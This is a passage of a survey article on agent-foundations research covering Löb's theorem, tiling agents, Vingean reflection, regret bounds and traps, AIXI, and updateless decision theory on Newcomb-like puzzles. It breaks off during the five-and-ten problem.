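# From proofs to regret bounds: tiling, Vingean reflection and Newcomb-like problems in learning theory

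## Background: agents, Löb's theorem and regret

Tiling, Vingean reflection and Newcomb-like problems are topics in the mathematical theory of agents, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Tiling and Vingean reflection concern an agent that can create a successor to act in its place, either a later version of itself or a new agent. A property tiles if an agent that has it would not choose to change it in itself or its successors. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor so much smarter that the agent cannot predict its particular actions. In a Newcomb-like problem, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, for example by filling a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will leave a smaller prize alone.

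Between 2013 and 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares, Patrick LaVictoire and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, treated tiling, Vingean reflection and Newcomb-like problems mostly as questions about what an agent can prove. From 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, and later Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, restated them as questions about what an agent can learn and how much it loses while learning.

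### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a system smarter than its designers may find plans that no test anticipated, so the designers also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well. This concern about testing led to the interest in mathematical proof, which is the strictest form such an understanding can take.

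A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated explicitly enough for a computer to check. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A sentence is provable if some proof ends with it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

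A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but not sound.

Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that PA, a theory of numbers, can also express facts about its own proofs. □A stands for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves A". Soundness for A is the sentence □A → A, meaning that if A is provable, A is true. No one sentence of arithmetic expresses soundness for every A, because no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. Logicians therefore work with the whole list of sentences □A → A, one for each A, and call it a reflection principle.

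Anyone who believes that PA is sound believes every item on that list. In 1955, Martin Löb determined which of those items PA itself can prove. His paper began with a narrower question from Leon Henkin about sentences that express their own provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Löb credited the general result to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

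**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove the statement "if PA proves A, then A" only when it already proves A, so the statement is no help in proving A. The same holds for any formal system that contains enough arithmetic.

LaVictoire's expository note *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* illustrates the theorem with the sentence "2 + 2 = 5". PA refutes that sentence, so "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" amounts to "PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove that it never proves 2 + 2 = 5, which is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same limit applies to true sentences that PA cannot prove. One example is Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero, so PA cannot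 prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds".

The proof is short. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* needs three facts about □:

- if PA proves X, then PA proves □X;
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y);
- PA proves □X → □□X.

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → A). In words, B is equivalent to "if B is provable, then A". Now assume PA proves □A → A.

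1. PA proves B → (□B → A). Putting this inside the box with the help of the first two facts, PA proves □B → (□□B → □A).
2. PA also proves □B → □□B, so it proves □B → □A.
3. By the assumption, PA proves □A → A, and hence □B → A.
4. But □B → A is equivalent to B, so PA proves B.
5. Then PA proves □B, and from □B and step 3 it proves A.

Löb's theorem matters for agents because an agent that reasons about its own future, or about a similarly built successor, has to reason about its own proofs. MIRI gave roughly this explanation in *New report* (2015), which announced LaVictoire's note, saying that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent that approves a successor only if it has a proof needs something like □A → A for sentences it has not yet proved. Löb's theorem blocks this, and the problem is known as the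 Löbian obstacle.

### Policies, environments and regret

Learning theory asks for less than proof. It lets an agent make mistakes, provided that they become negligible in the long run.

In the basic set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation along with a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. A policy takes a history and gives probabilities for the next action, while an environment takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore an expected reward. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes this set-up in detail, but uses losses instead of rewards, which changes only the signs.

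Rewards could go on forever, so the theory discounts them. Choose a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value of policy π in environment e is

V(π, e, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E means the expected value and the factor (1 − γ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The regret of π compares this with the best that an agent could have done had it known e from the start:

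Reg(π, e, γ) = max over π′ of V(π′, e, γ) − V(π, e, γ).

This is the definition in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), apart from notation. The factor (1 − γ) makes it behave like average regret per step. Dividing by (1 − γ) gives something like total regret over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

The two quantities can move in opposite directions even in a two-armed bandit, the simplest case with anything to learn. An agent has two levers, one that pays a coin 80% of the time and one that pays a coin 20% of the time, and does not know which is which. It follows a crude rule of trying each lever a fixed number of times, then staying with whichever paid more, or picking one at random if they tie. The rule allows more trials when the run is longer.

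| Pulls in all | Trials of each lever | Chance of settling on the worse lever | Total regret (coins) | Average regret per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.0% | 4.1 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.16% | 6.9 | 0.0069 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.014% | 9.8 | 0.00098 |

Each pull of the worse lever costs 0.6 coins on average. In the run of 100 pulls, the five trials of that lever cost 3 coins, and the 2% chance of spending the other 90 pulls on it adds about 1.1 coins to the expected loss. Total regret grows by roughly three coins for every tenfold increase in the length of the run, so the average regret per pull falls towards zero. An agent that always pulls the left lever has no regret if that lever is the better one, but otherwise its average regret stays at 0.6 coins per pull.

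The figures in the table are the same whichever lever is the good one, which motivates the next definition. A set of environments is a learnable class if there is one family of policies, with a policy for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the set as γ approaches 1. The policy can depend on the agent's patience, γ, just as the number of trials above depends on the length of the run, but it cannot depend on which environment is the true one.

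A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every environment in the class nonzero probability, then the Bayesian agent's policies also learn the class. An agent with such a prior needs no separate rule for exploring, because exploration already increases its expected reward.

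### Traps

Now the agent has two buttons instead of the levers. One sends it to heaven, where it gets reward 1 at every step forever, and the other to hell, where it gets 0 forever. The buttons are unlabeled, and the agent can't test one without pressing it or go back afterwards. The example comes from an environment Marcus Hutter described in a book on universal artificial intelligence.

Suppose button A leads to heaven in environment X, and button B does in environment Y. The class {X} is learnable by the policy "press A", and {Y} by "press B". The class {X, Y} is not learnable, because the agent has nothing harmless to try first to find out which environment it is in. A policy that presses A with probability p has regret 1 − p in X and p in Y. These sum to 1 for every γ, so the regret is at least 1/2 in at least one of the environments.

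A trap is an action, such as pressing the wrong button, that causes a large, irreversible and avoidable loss of future reward. If every policy ends in the same bad state, no action is a trap, and regret is zero because it measures only avoidable loss.

A Bayesian agent can still choose by maximizing expected reward. If it gives X probability 0.4 and Y probability 0.6, it presses B and expects a reward of 0.6, which is the most any policy can expect under that prior. But in X its regret is 1, and later evidence cannot reduce it. Whether a situation contains a trap also depends on which uncertainty the theorist assigns to the agent's ignorance and which to chance in the world. Suppose a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button is good after the agent has pressed one. The agent has the same prospects as one that thinks X and Y equally likely, but because there is only one environment,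 and the best possible value in it is one half, every policy that presses a button has zero regret.

Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assumption. As Kosoy describes the field, researchers either assume that the environment has no traps or divide time into episodes and judge each one from the state it starts in, even if an earlier disaster caused that state. Algorithms designed for episodic guarantees explore at random and, in Kosoy's words, "eventually enter *every trap they encounter*", which is tolerable in a simulator but not in surgery. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the treatment of traps a big open question for both theories. The question bears directly on successors, since handing control to a bad one looks like a clear case of an irreversible mistake.

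### Realizability and AIXI

All these guarantees hold for environments in the class. A problem is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. For a Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses, this means the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. If the true environment is not among the hypotheses, the problem is non-realizable and the theorems above do not apply.

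*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a companion to the tutorial on reinforcement learning, uses coin flips to show how badly Bayesian prediction can go wrong. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias and treats all biases as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the estimate converges to it. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles near one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the agent ends each long run giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, and the next run lands entirely on the other side. An agent that bets on the likelier side therefore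 loses for roughly the first third of every run, even though the sequence follows a simple rule.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, tries to avoid this by including every environment that a computer program could simulate among its hypotheses. It extends Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s to an agent that acts. A program ℓ bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ). At every step, AIXI discards the programs that are inconsistent with the history and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest, taking into account what it will learn on the way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. Some assumptions are necessary because X and Y are both computable and no policy does well in both.

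AIXI is an ideal Bayesian agent, and most of the later work departs from it. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, meaning that they are outside the world they model and larger than it. A real agent is a small part of its world, so it cannot hold an exact model of the whole world or, in general, of a smarter successor or a predictor that is simulating it. These situations are non-realizable for an ordinary Bayesian agent, and this led Kosoy and Appel to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe an environment only in part.

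## The tiling problem and the Löbian obstacle, 2013 to 2015

### Trust without prediction

An agent with no exact model of a smarter successor has to decide whether to trust it by reasoning about it in general terms, not by forecasting what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this a requirement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and called it the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Soares and Fallenstein explain that if a parent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter.

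A chess player who decides to think for another minute is in a similar position. The article *Vingean reflection* points out that the player cannot predict its exact thoughts, but would not take the extra minute if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

The principle rules out some standard tools. In backwards induction, a planner works out the last move of a game first, then the one before it, and so on, which requires computing the successor's choice at every point. According to MIRI's summary of Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report on Vingean reflection, the usual framework of expected utility maximization also violates the principle. Fallenstein and Soares turned to formal proof instead. They doubted that real agents would act on proofs alone, but saw proof as the best formal model then available of one agent reasoning abstractly about another.

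### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper introduced tiling agents, named for the repeating pattern that forms when each agent approves a successor much like itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, credits MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 with refining the work.

The basic agent, M₁, has a goal G and reasons in a formal system S. It takes an action a only if it has found a proof in S of "if M₁ takes a, then G". One action open to M₁ is to build a successor, M₂, which follows the same rule but looks for proofs in a system T. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) states the conditions in roughly this form. M₁ would like to reason from them as follows.

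1. From M₂'s program, M₁ proves that for every action b, if M₂ takes b, then T proves "if M₂ takes b, then G".
2. M₁ also proves that if it builds M₂, then M₂ will take some action.
3. So if M₁ builds M₂, then M₂ takes some action b for which T proves "if M₂ takes b, then G".
4. For every action b, if T proves "if M₂ takes b, then G", then it is true that if M₂ takes b, then G.
5. So if M₁ builds M₂, then G.

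Line 5 is what M₁'s rule requires. The argument also satisfies the Vingean principle, because M₂'s actions appear in it only as "every action" or "some action", so M₁ never has to work out which one M₂ will choose.

The trouble is line 4, which has the form □A → A, where A is "if M₂ takes b, then G". Suppose T is the same system as S. By Löb's theorem, S can prove line 4 only if it already proves A for every action b. M₁ would then have to prove, for each action and without relying on M₂'s proofs, that M₂ will not take the action or that G will follow if it does. If M₁ could prove this, it would not need to trust M₂'s reasoning. If it cannot prove this, it cannot complete the argument and will not build even an exact copy of itself.

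Giving the successor a stronger system doesn't help. If T visibly includes all of S, then trusting T means trusting S as well, and Löb's theorem applies again. M₁ can therefore use the argument only for a successor whose system is weaker than its own in some respect.

The obstacle also arises when the agent has no single all-or-nothing goal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derived it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* for an agent that only has to show that an action is no worse than a default. A fallback policy gives the agent a default action for each observation, which may be as simple as "do nothing". A clever but untrusted program, the suggester, can propose a different action if it supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and if the check fails, the agent takes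 the default action.

People can see that this design is safe because the agent takes either the default action or one it has proved to be no worse. Now suppose the agent is considering a successor of the same design and can prove that the successor's default policy is at least as good as its own. It must still show that the successor will do no worse than that new default. The same argument would show this, but it assumes that whatever the verifier accepts is true. If both agents use the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove this assumption only if it can also prove that every action is at least as good as the new default, which would make the new default the worst possible policy. The agent therefore can't use its designers' reason for trusting it to trust a copy of itself.

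Fallenstein and Soares found the same problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. It has an additional difficulty because its default is to stay as it is. If its proof system were inconsistent, its verifier would accept a proof of anything, and might by luck accept the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove that its system is consistent. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

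### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that lets the agent trust successors with an equally strong system doesn't fix the problem, because the axiom makes the agent's system inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares gave an example, using very little logic, of the bad decisions that can result.

An agent wants a button to get pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. Its situation is the same at every later step, so it reasons the same way each time and never presses the button.

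Each step of trust looks reasonable, but every version of the agent relies on a later version to press the button. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has no axiom of self-trust, so it cannot prove that waiting is good enough and presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. A repair that removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes the dilemma similarly: the strongest patches are inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to putting things off indefinitely.

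The example depends on a goal that is met equally well whenever the button is pressed. If the reward for pressing the button shrinks with every step, pressing it later is worse than pressing it now, so "it gets pressed either way" is no longer a reason to wait.

### Partial escapes

One workaround is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms to the effect that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 4 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for a successor that uses T₅. All these systems are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a certain very large infinite set, which is a common assumption in set theory. But an agent that starts at T₇ reaches T₀ after seven rewrites and can't justify an eighth by the same argument. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only delay this, and the designers would have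 to choose the maximum number of rewrites in advance.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each Tₙ can trust Tₙ₊₁ on a limited class of statements, so rewrites can continue indefinitely, each moving from Tₙ to Tₙ₊₁. The statements must have the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to time t", where a computer can check each case. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if the environment is computable, because any violation would occur by some definite time. Fallenstein and Soares showed that comparisons of discounted reward can have this form too. Rewards far in the future add at most a small, known amount to the total, so the agent can compare two policies through calculations that each cover a finite number of steps.

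Parametric polymorphism, a technique that came out of the same line of work, allows every agent in the chain to use one system. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for many types of input. One way to set it up is to add to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, along with an axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

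When κ > 0, the system's axioms state that its theorems are true with κ reduced by one. This reduction is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. Induction on κ shows that the axioms are sound. When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the axioms hold trivially and everything the system proves is true. When κ is 1, the axioms state only that the theorems are true when κ is 0, which the first case established. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on through every whole number.

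Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove "if I take this action, there will be no disaster for κ steps". M₁ considers using one safe step to build M₂, which follows the same rule. If κ is 0, M₁ has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, M₁ can infer from the axiom that M₂'s action will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the building step makes κ steps, so M₁ approves. M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way. The system's theorems hold for every value of κ, so a proof of safety for κ steps implies safety for any number of steps.

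The technique has two drawbacks. First, it works only for goals that, if they fail, fail by a definite time. "The button gets pressed within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, so an agent can't prove it in general. Second, trust in ordinary facts weakens along the chain. If M₂ proves a theorem A that does not mention κ, M₁ can conclude only "if κ > 0, then A". If M₂ learned of the theorem in the same way from M₃, M₁ gets "if κ > 1, then A", and the condition becomes harder to meet with each link. No agent in the chain can remove the condition, because κ might be 0. Readers of the paper disagreed about whether this makes the chain finite in effect. One reply in the discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* was that an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build the next agent.

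Weaver, a mathematician who attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013, began with simpler failures of trust. In one, a machine may act once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the machine's own system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can then establish that A is provable, but cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. Weaver told MIRI in an interview that such results are paradoxes in the sense of being highly counterintuitive, not outright contradictions.

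The machine's designers could let it act on a proof that A is provable as well as on a proof of A. That would let it use the assistant's report, but the machine might instead prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Weaver solved this by adding a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Under Weaver's axioms, A implies "A is assertible", but the reverse does not hold in general, and neither does the usual law that every sentence is true or false. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the machine may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A, it can use both the assistant's report and the either-or sentence. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible.

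An assistant that acts on its own is a harder case, because the machine has to approve all the assistant's future judgments at once. Weaver describes two constructions for this case from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. In each, an infinite sequence of agents can justify activating one another, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start. Weaver called the constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor" that was probably unavoidable.

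In Weaver's own construction, all the agents use the same system but have different rules for acting. To act, M₁ must prove that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that G. M₂ needs κ₂ layers of assertibility, M₃ needs κ₃, and each κ is one more than the next. When M₁ reasons about M₂, it can conclude that M₂'s theorems are assertible, which adds one layer to M₂'s κ₂ and gives M₁ the κ₁ layers it needs.

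No ordinary whole number can begin such a sequence, since counting down by ones eventually reaches zero. But any finite number of the equations κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on has an ordinary solution, and a proof can use only finitely many of them, so they cause no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. M₁ therefore establishes something weaker than G about its successor, namely G beneath an indefinite number of layers of assertibility, which the construction gives no way to remove.

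Other researchers changed the logic itself: Löb-safe logics, which date from 2024, use axioms for knowledge and belief chosen to avoid the obstacle.

### The case for proof

All this work assumes that an agent should want something as strict as proof before it changes itself. The main argument is that small risks add up. Suppose an agent makes a billion modifications, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal. On average, a thousand of them will corrupt it. For a 99% chance that none do, the risk per modification would have to be about one in 100 billion, if the risks are independent.

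Ordinary careful thinking is far less reliable than that. Suppose a computer emulation of a human brain tries to make itself superintelligent through a billion mostly small changes while keeping its values. If it relies on human judgment, it will probably either lose its values along the way or realize how much confidence each change requires and refuse most of them. Proof can avoid this problem because the changes no longer carry separate risks of error. If the proof system is sound and the checker works, every verified claim is true, however many there are.

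Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about an agent's surroundings, but argue that it suits reasoning about source code. They expect a self-improving system to use it when the system needs very high confidence in a property of a later version's code. Soares and Fallenstein compare this with autopilot software, for which engineers often use formal methods. A self-improving system could still do most of its reasoning less strictly.

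The natural objection is that ordinary confidence is enough. People predict their own and others' behavior reasonably well without proving anything, and Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this. Engineers also verify complicated programs by grouping their possible states into a finite number of cases and checking each one. An agent could choose only modifications that are easy to verify and require a safety proof for each.

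Defenders of the research replied that they had started from the same demand for a safety proof with each modification. Someone who calls the resulting agent safe is assuming that what it proves is true, and the agent needs the same assumption to approve a successor that follows the same rule. Checking cases works for a program whose behavior the checker can describe in detail, but not for the millionth successor in a chain, which runs on principles that nobody at the start understands. The first agent would need a general argument that safe agents build safe successors. The defenders agreed that Löb's theorem does not constrain human reasoning, but doubted that such reasoning could remain reliable over a billion changes.

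An agent can't avoid the obstacle by settling for a proof of "if my system is consistent, then this action is good". Proving that in Peano arithmetic is the same as proving "this action is good" in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Löb's theorem applies to this larger system too.

The defenders' reply is convincing about the need for a general argument, but less so about the need for certainty. Adding up the risks over a billion changes assumes that no mistake is ever corrected. A later version can repair a faulty sorting routine, but a corrupted goal is more dangerous because an agent with it may no longer want the old goal back. The relevant error rate therefore counts only mistakes that successors cannot or will not undo, and none of the proof-based models provided an estimate of it.

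It was also unclear how much of the difficulty was specific to proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents tile. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox reappeared, in almost the same form, in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaced proofs with probabilities to get around the obstacle. This change was therefore not enough by itself to make trust safe.

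### What a solution had to deliver

The summary of a MIRI summer workshop, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, called the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory", even though they dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It added that, with both test problems solved, it was harder to see what was still wrong. The literature from 2013 to 2015 asked for more than solutions to these two examples. A full solution would have these features:

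- An agent can approve a successor that reasons at least as powerfully as it does, including an exact copy of itself.
- The approvals can continue indefinitely, with no limit fixed in advance and no gradual loss of strength.
- The agent does not have to predict the successor's particular actions.
- Its confidence is high enough to survive a very large number of modifications.
- The trust is justified: the agent rejects harmful successors, and the chain achieves its goal instead of forever leaving the work to the next member.
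- The agent treats its successors as part of the world, so it can consider a radically different design by the same standards as a small edit to its own code.
- The method extends to agents that are uncertain about the world and about the results of their own calculations.

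## Newcomb-like puzzles in the proof-based setting, 2009 to 2015

If an agent can reason about its successor by studying the successor's program, others can study the agent's program and act on what they expect it to do. Researchers working on tiling therefore also needed a rule for choosing well when others can predict the choice. They tested candidate rules on a small set of puzzles.

### Four puzzles

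In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A visibly contains $1,000. Box B is closed, and it contains $1,000,000 if a predictor earlier predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing otherwise. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time.

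The version with transparent boxes has the same payoffs, but the agent sees what is in B before choosing. The predictor fills B if it expects that the agent would take only B on seeing the million.

Vladimir Nesov introduced another puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

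In XOR blackmail, the agent has heard a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both ("XOR" means "exclusive or"). The agent has just received the letter, which explains all this.

### What the decision theories recommend

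Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what the action causes and holds everything else fixed. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the response that it would have wanted to commit to before making any observation.

| Puzzle | CDT | EDT | UDT |
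|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only B | Take only B |
| Transparent boxes, B full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only B |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent expects $990,000 if it takes only B and $11,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in B, so it takes both boxes to get $1,000 more. The predictor anticipates this choice and usually leaves B empty. UDT compares policies, and because the prediction depends on the policy, it calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT.

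With transparent boxes, an EDT agent that sees the million in box B gets no further evidence about the contents from its own choice. It compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, so the predictor usually leaves B empty. A UDT agent compares policies before it looks. Taking only B when it is full, and both boxes when B is empty, earns $990,010 on average, while always taking both earns $11,000.

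In counterfactual mugging, CDT and EDT agents know that the coin has landed tails, so they expect nothing in return for the $100. A UDT agent pays, however, because before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

An EDT agent pays the blackmailer because, given the letter, paying means there are no termites. But whether the agent pays only determines whether the letter arrives in houses with termites or in houses without them, not which houses have termites. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gave an earlier form of the puzzle, with a demand for $100 million and a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. In the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, an agent that pays loses $100 million and one that refuses loses nothing.

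### The case for choosing before looking

A CDT or EDT agent would agree to the terms of counterfactual mugging if asked before the coin toss, but would refuse afterwards. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that such an agent has an incentive to modify itself. CDT and EDT therefore do not tile in these situations.

This suggests that designers could start with a CDT agent and let it repair itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the repair would be incomplete, because the agent would protect itself only against predictions made from its code after the change. Suppose a blackmailer already has a copy of the agent's original code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the blackmailer decides, the agent can rewrite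 itself so that it never pays. The blackmailer is using the old copy to predict whether the agent will make this change, but a CDT agent declines to make it, because nothing it does now can cause the old copy to behave differently. Under some assumptions, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

UDT avoids this by treating a decision as the output of an algorithm, which is the same wherever the algorithm runs. Wei Dai proposed this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes the universe as a program that calls the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. The agent asks how the program would run if the algorithm gave one output or another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out a later form in which the agent chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs, with the highest value of

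EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The sum runs over possible histories E of the universe. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. The agent then outputs what the best mapping assigns to its actual input. Dai did not explain how to calculate M, and assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition" for it.

Many philosophers reject the advice to take only one box when both are transparent. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who take one box usually end up richer. Schwarz was responding to functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Their reply to the charge that such puzzles reward irrationality is that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, so any agent can get the million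 by predictably taking one box. Schwarz judges the act once the boxes are in view, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge the procedure that leads to it. Someone designing an agent must choose its procedure before the predictor arrives, and at that point even CDT favors building an agent that takes one box. This gives designers a good reason to be interested in UDT, but it doesn't settle what is rational for an agent that already sees the million.

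The best policy under UDT also depends on the probabilities the agent starts with. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, which pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. If an agent is going to meet one of the two predictors, refusing is the better policy when the chance of meeting the second is more than about a third.

### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev made UDT precise by replacing Dai's mathematical intuition with a search for proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent is a program A inside a universe program U, and it has the source code of both. For Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to make the prediction and fill box B, then again to get the actual choice, and returns the money the agent receives. For each action, A looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes this action, then U returns this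 amount". A then takes the action with the highest proven amount.

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if A takes one box, then U returns 1,000,000" and "if A takes both, then U returns 1,000". Both proofs need only the code of U, because the prediction and the choice are outputs of the same program. The agent therefore takes one box. It doesn't need to be told where its copies are, as long as PA can prove that they behave as it does.

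Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the current outcome. With the stolen code, the outcomes are losses of 0, 100 and 150 million dollars. The procedure starts with a loss of 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, since the blackmailer targets agents that pay, but it finds a proof that refusing does, so it returns "refuse".

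The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a search would ever end, to establish that no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they wanted a definition of the best choice, which a practical program could then approximate. Their definition also has trouble with chance events, where an action may have no single provable outcome. An agent that follows it can also lose to a weaker reasoner. In a game of Slepnev's, a human and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who expects the agent to predict the move perfectly can write 9, and the agent's best provable reply is 1.

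### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search can fail even when no one predicts the agent. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and the universe program pays it the amount it takes. In an example by Demski and Garrabrant, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to x dollars and taking $10 leads to y dollars. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

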